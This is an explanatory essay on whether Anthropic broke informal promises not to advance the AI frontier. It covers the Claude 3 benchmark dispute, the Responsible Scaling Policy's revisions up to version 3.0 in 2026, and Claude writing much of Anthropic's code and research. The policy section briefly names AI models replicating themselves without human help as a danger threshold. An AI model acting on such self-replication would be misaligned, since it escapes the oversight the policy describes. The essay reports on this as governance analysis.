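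Some people who talked to Dario Amodei recall a firmer commitment. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz had the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post suggests that this was the general feeling about Anthropic around 2022, though never a hard public commitment. Moskovitz's own statement later disappeared from the internet, but another forum member reported seeing it.

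The writer known as Gwern described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. He understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only its second-best ones to the public and wait for someone else to advance before catching up. The first two public versions of Claude fitted this description, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

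Others had not heard that Anthropic would hold back. One employee recalled investigating the company's strategy before joining and never concluding that it would refrain from advancing the state of the art. The employee understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. Another person, closely involved in the community since before Anthropic existed, had basically never heard of a commitment until people accused the company of breaking it.

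Anthropic apparently told investors a more ambitious story. In a leaked pitch deck, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The deck is the only one of these private statements that survives as a document from the time; Gwern wrote down his recollection about 17 months after the conversation.

Gwern thought the pitch and the private assurances could both have been honest, because a company can be far ahead without selling its best model. He imagined a market with two leading developers, where newcomers give up because either leader could drive them out of business by releasing improvements it had held back. A critic doubted that investors would provide billions of dollars on the understanding that Anthropic would never offer a substantially better product than its main rival. Someone replied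 that a start-up, evidently OpenAI, had raised tens of billions while telling investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

In 2024 a LessWrong member asked Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The member reported in the LessWrong discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that the company said no. That answer is good evidence about Anthropic's policy in 2024, but it doesn't establish what Amodei told people in 2022.

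Amodei probably said that Anthropic intended to avoid leading with public releases, and some listeners took this as a commitment. One reader guessed from public information that the intention changed in late 2022 or early 2023, after ChatGPT had intensified the race. If so, Anthropic never wrote down the old policy or told the people relying on it that it had changed.

### The dispute over Claude 3

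Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, prompted these recollections. The company said that its largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests, and that being at the frontier was the best way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Willison called the results "a really big deal" in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its release. He noted that Anthropic had reported the scores itself.

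Claude 3 Opus's lead over GPT-4 was smaller than it looked. *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, the main LessWrong discussion, pointed out that most of the comparisons were with the original GPT-4 of March 2023. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Opus on every test where both had scores, and Anthropic had acknowledged in a footnote that higher scores existed. One reader tested both models on 267 word puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. Opus may still have been the best model at graduate-level science questions, for which nobody had yet published a GPT-4 Turbo score.

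A critic argued that either Claude 3 was not the best model and its advertising was misleading, or it was the best and Anthropic had misled people by letting them believe it would not release such a model. The critic suspected that Anthropic had been vague on purpose, since engineers who worry about safety would rather work for a company that isn't racing. Anthropic's defenders replied that releasing a model comparable to one OpenAI had released a year earlier was consistent with staying behind the frontier. They thought people had heard what they wanted to hear, but at least one of them agreed that Anthropic had benefited from the impression.

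A reply to *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the release, said that breaking a deployment commitment was really bad, but that it wasn't clear whether the release had directly increased the risk. One model slightly better or worse than GPT-4 can hardly have changed the pace of AI much. The more lasting damage was to trust in AI companies' private assurances. In the later LessWrong discussion, a commenter advised people to treat any lab's commitment as a statement of what it currently expects to want, unless someone could sue or fine the lab for breaking it.

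### The written pledge to pause

By then Anthropic had made a different public commitment, its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), published on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2 at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help.

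Each level required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards in place. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The company would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computation. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still about a factor of six below the danger level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be about a factor of 1.5 below that level.

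In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems on Anthropic's internal coding test, up from 38% for Claude 3 Opus, but it did not reach the fourfold threshold for a full set of safety tests. A commenter in the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* discussion thought the threshold might be too high if a model could improve that much without crossing it.

The policy did not limit how far Anthropic could get ahead of its rivals, as long as it had the right safeguards. But the company wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. It allowed for loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

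Anthropic revised the policy several times over the next two and a half years:

| Version | Date | Main change affecting restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic pledges to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer interval between regular tests, from three months to six; no fixed sixfold margin |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for each new level in advance |
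| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pausing depends on what competitors do |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the month it published that version, the company put its level 3 protections into use, including programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop these protections.

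### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research. It admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Scott Alexander had used similar reasoning in 2022 to argue against campaigning for a slowdown.

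Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the change as a move away from the company tying itself to the mast.

In a longer explanation, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to meet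 the highest security standards. The research organisation RAND had judged in a report that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Changing the pledge openly was more honest than keeping it in name only. However, the danger of pausing alone was not new. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and it promised to hold its own models to the standard regardless. The ambiguous tests were a better reason to revise the policy, but they would also have justified a rule to pause when the evidence was unclear.

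The new policy still requires delay in two situations, both involving what Anthropic calls highly capable models, which are roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet match them.

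The second condition could be hard to satisfy, because one careless company is enough to free Anthropic from the obligation. If there were four such competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be 41%. If other laboratories adopted the same rule, each could cite the same careless company. Katja Grace's model of a race had a better outcome when everyone held back, but that outcome depended on the players trusting one another, whereas Anthropic requires strong evidence.

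In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix of commitments related to competitors. The unconditional pledge was not in place when Anthropic delayed pre-training that November.

### Anthropic's lead and Claude's share of the work

Anthropic's models led several measures of capability in 2025 and 2026, though rivals often overtook them. METR, the nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, at 320 minutes and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 214. METR later corrected its method, which reduced recent figures by up to a fifth. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, taking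 first place. Another Claude model had shared the lead with GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

In "When AI builds itself" (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

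These figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work. The share of code Claude writes is also a poor measure of progress, because much of that code may be routine while people make the decisions that matter. As a rough estimate, if Claude finished its 26% of the research instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster, well short of the doubling that defines a highly capable model. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since Claude's part takes time and someone has to check it.

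The rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months matters more than either figure. In 2023 Anthropic kept its capabilities research private to avoid speeding up AI. But its methods can speed up its own next model even if it doesn't publish them, and a company that automates its research may gain more from its methods than it would lose by helping rivals.

### Influence with and without the best model

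Anthropic's defenders argue that a company that holds back gives up influence, and that Anthropic's strong position lets it fund safety research and get governments to listen. Few nonprofits could match its spending on safety research or its donation to Public First Action. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the head of Anthropic's main rival agreed, a response outside critics had rarely won.

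Some of Anthropic's clearest influence dates from before it had the best model. It published the first Responsible Scaling Policy when its best public model was Claude 2. By Anthropic's own account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Dario Amodei presented the policy at Bletchley Park in November 2023 (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

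In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (December 2023), Jared Kaplan told US senators why Anthropic existed. MIRI's chief executive spoke at the same forum, although MIRI had no model. Building large models may have helped Anthropic influence other laboratories, but it doesn't seem to have needed to lead the field to do so, or to be heard by governments.

The 2022 delay also counts against the claim that restraint is ruinous. Anthropic let OpenAI release a chatbot first, then matched the original GPT-4 within about 15 months of ChatGPT's release. Waiting may be a greater disadvantage now that companies have begun using their models to build the next ones, but Anthropic's history includes no example of a pause that made it lose its competitive position.

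Critics' main charges are that holding Claude back changed little once ChatGPT appeared, and that Anthropic then sped up the race. The first is largely right, although Anthropic could not have known in the spring of 2022 when a rival would release something similar. On the second, Claude 3 gave OpenAI its first consistent challenger on the standard tests, and a company with a serious rival has less reason to wait. One defender suggested that Anthropic had at least diverted money from more dangerous developers. A critic doubted that this had made it harder for OpenAI to raise funds, and the defender conceded that most of the money would not have gone to OpenAI anyway. Some of it might have gone to start-ups that cared less about safety, or stayed inside Google, but those alternatives might also have advanced AI more slowly than Anthropic did.

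Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic despite his fears about AI, has answered a similar criticism. He denied that AI would have arrived much later without his money, but thought the criticism was partly fair, because several investors could each truthfully say the same even if their decisions together mattered a great deal.

A lead could also give Anthropic time to be careful, if it were willing to give up some of that lead. Its current policy requires it to do so only when the lead is significant. In September 2026, Opus 5.5 had led the Artificial Analysis index for about a week.
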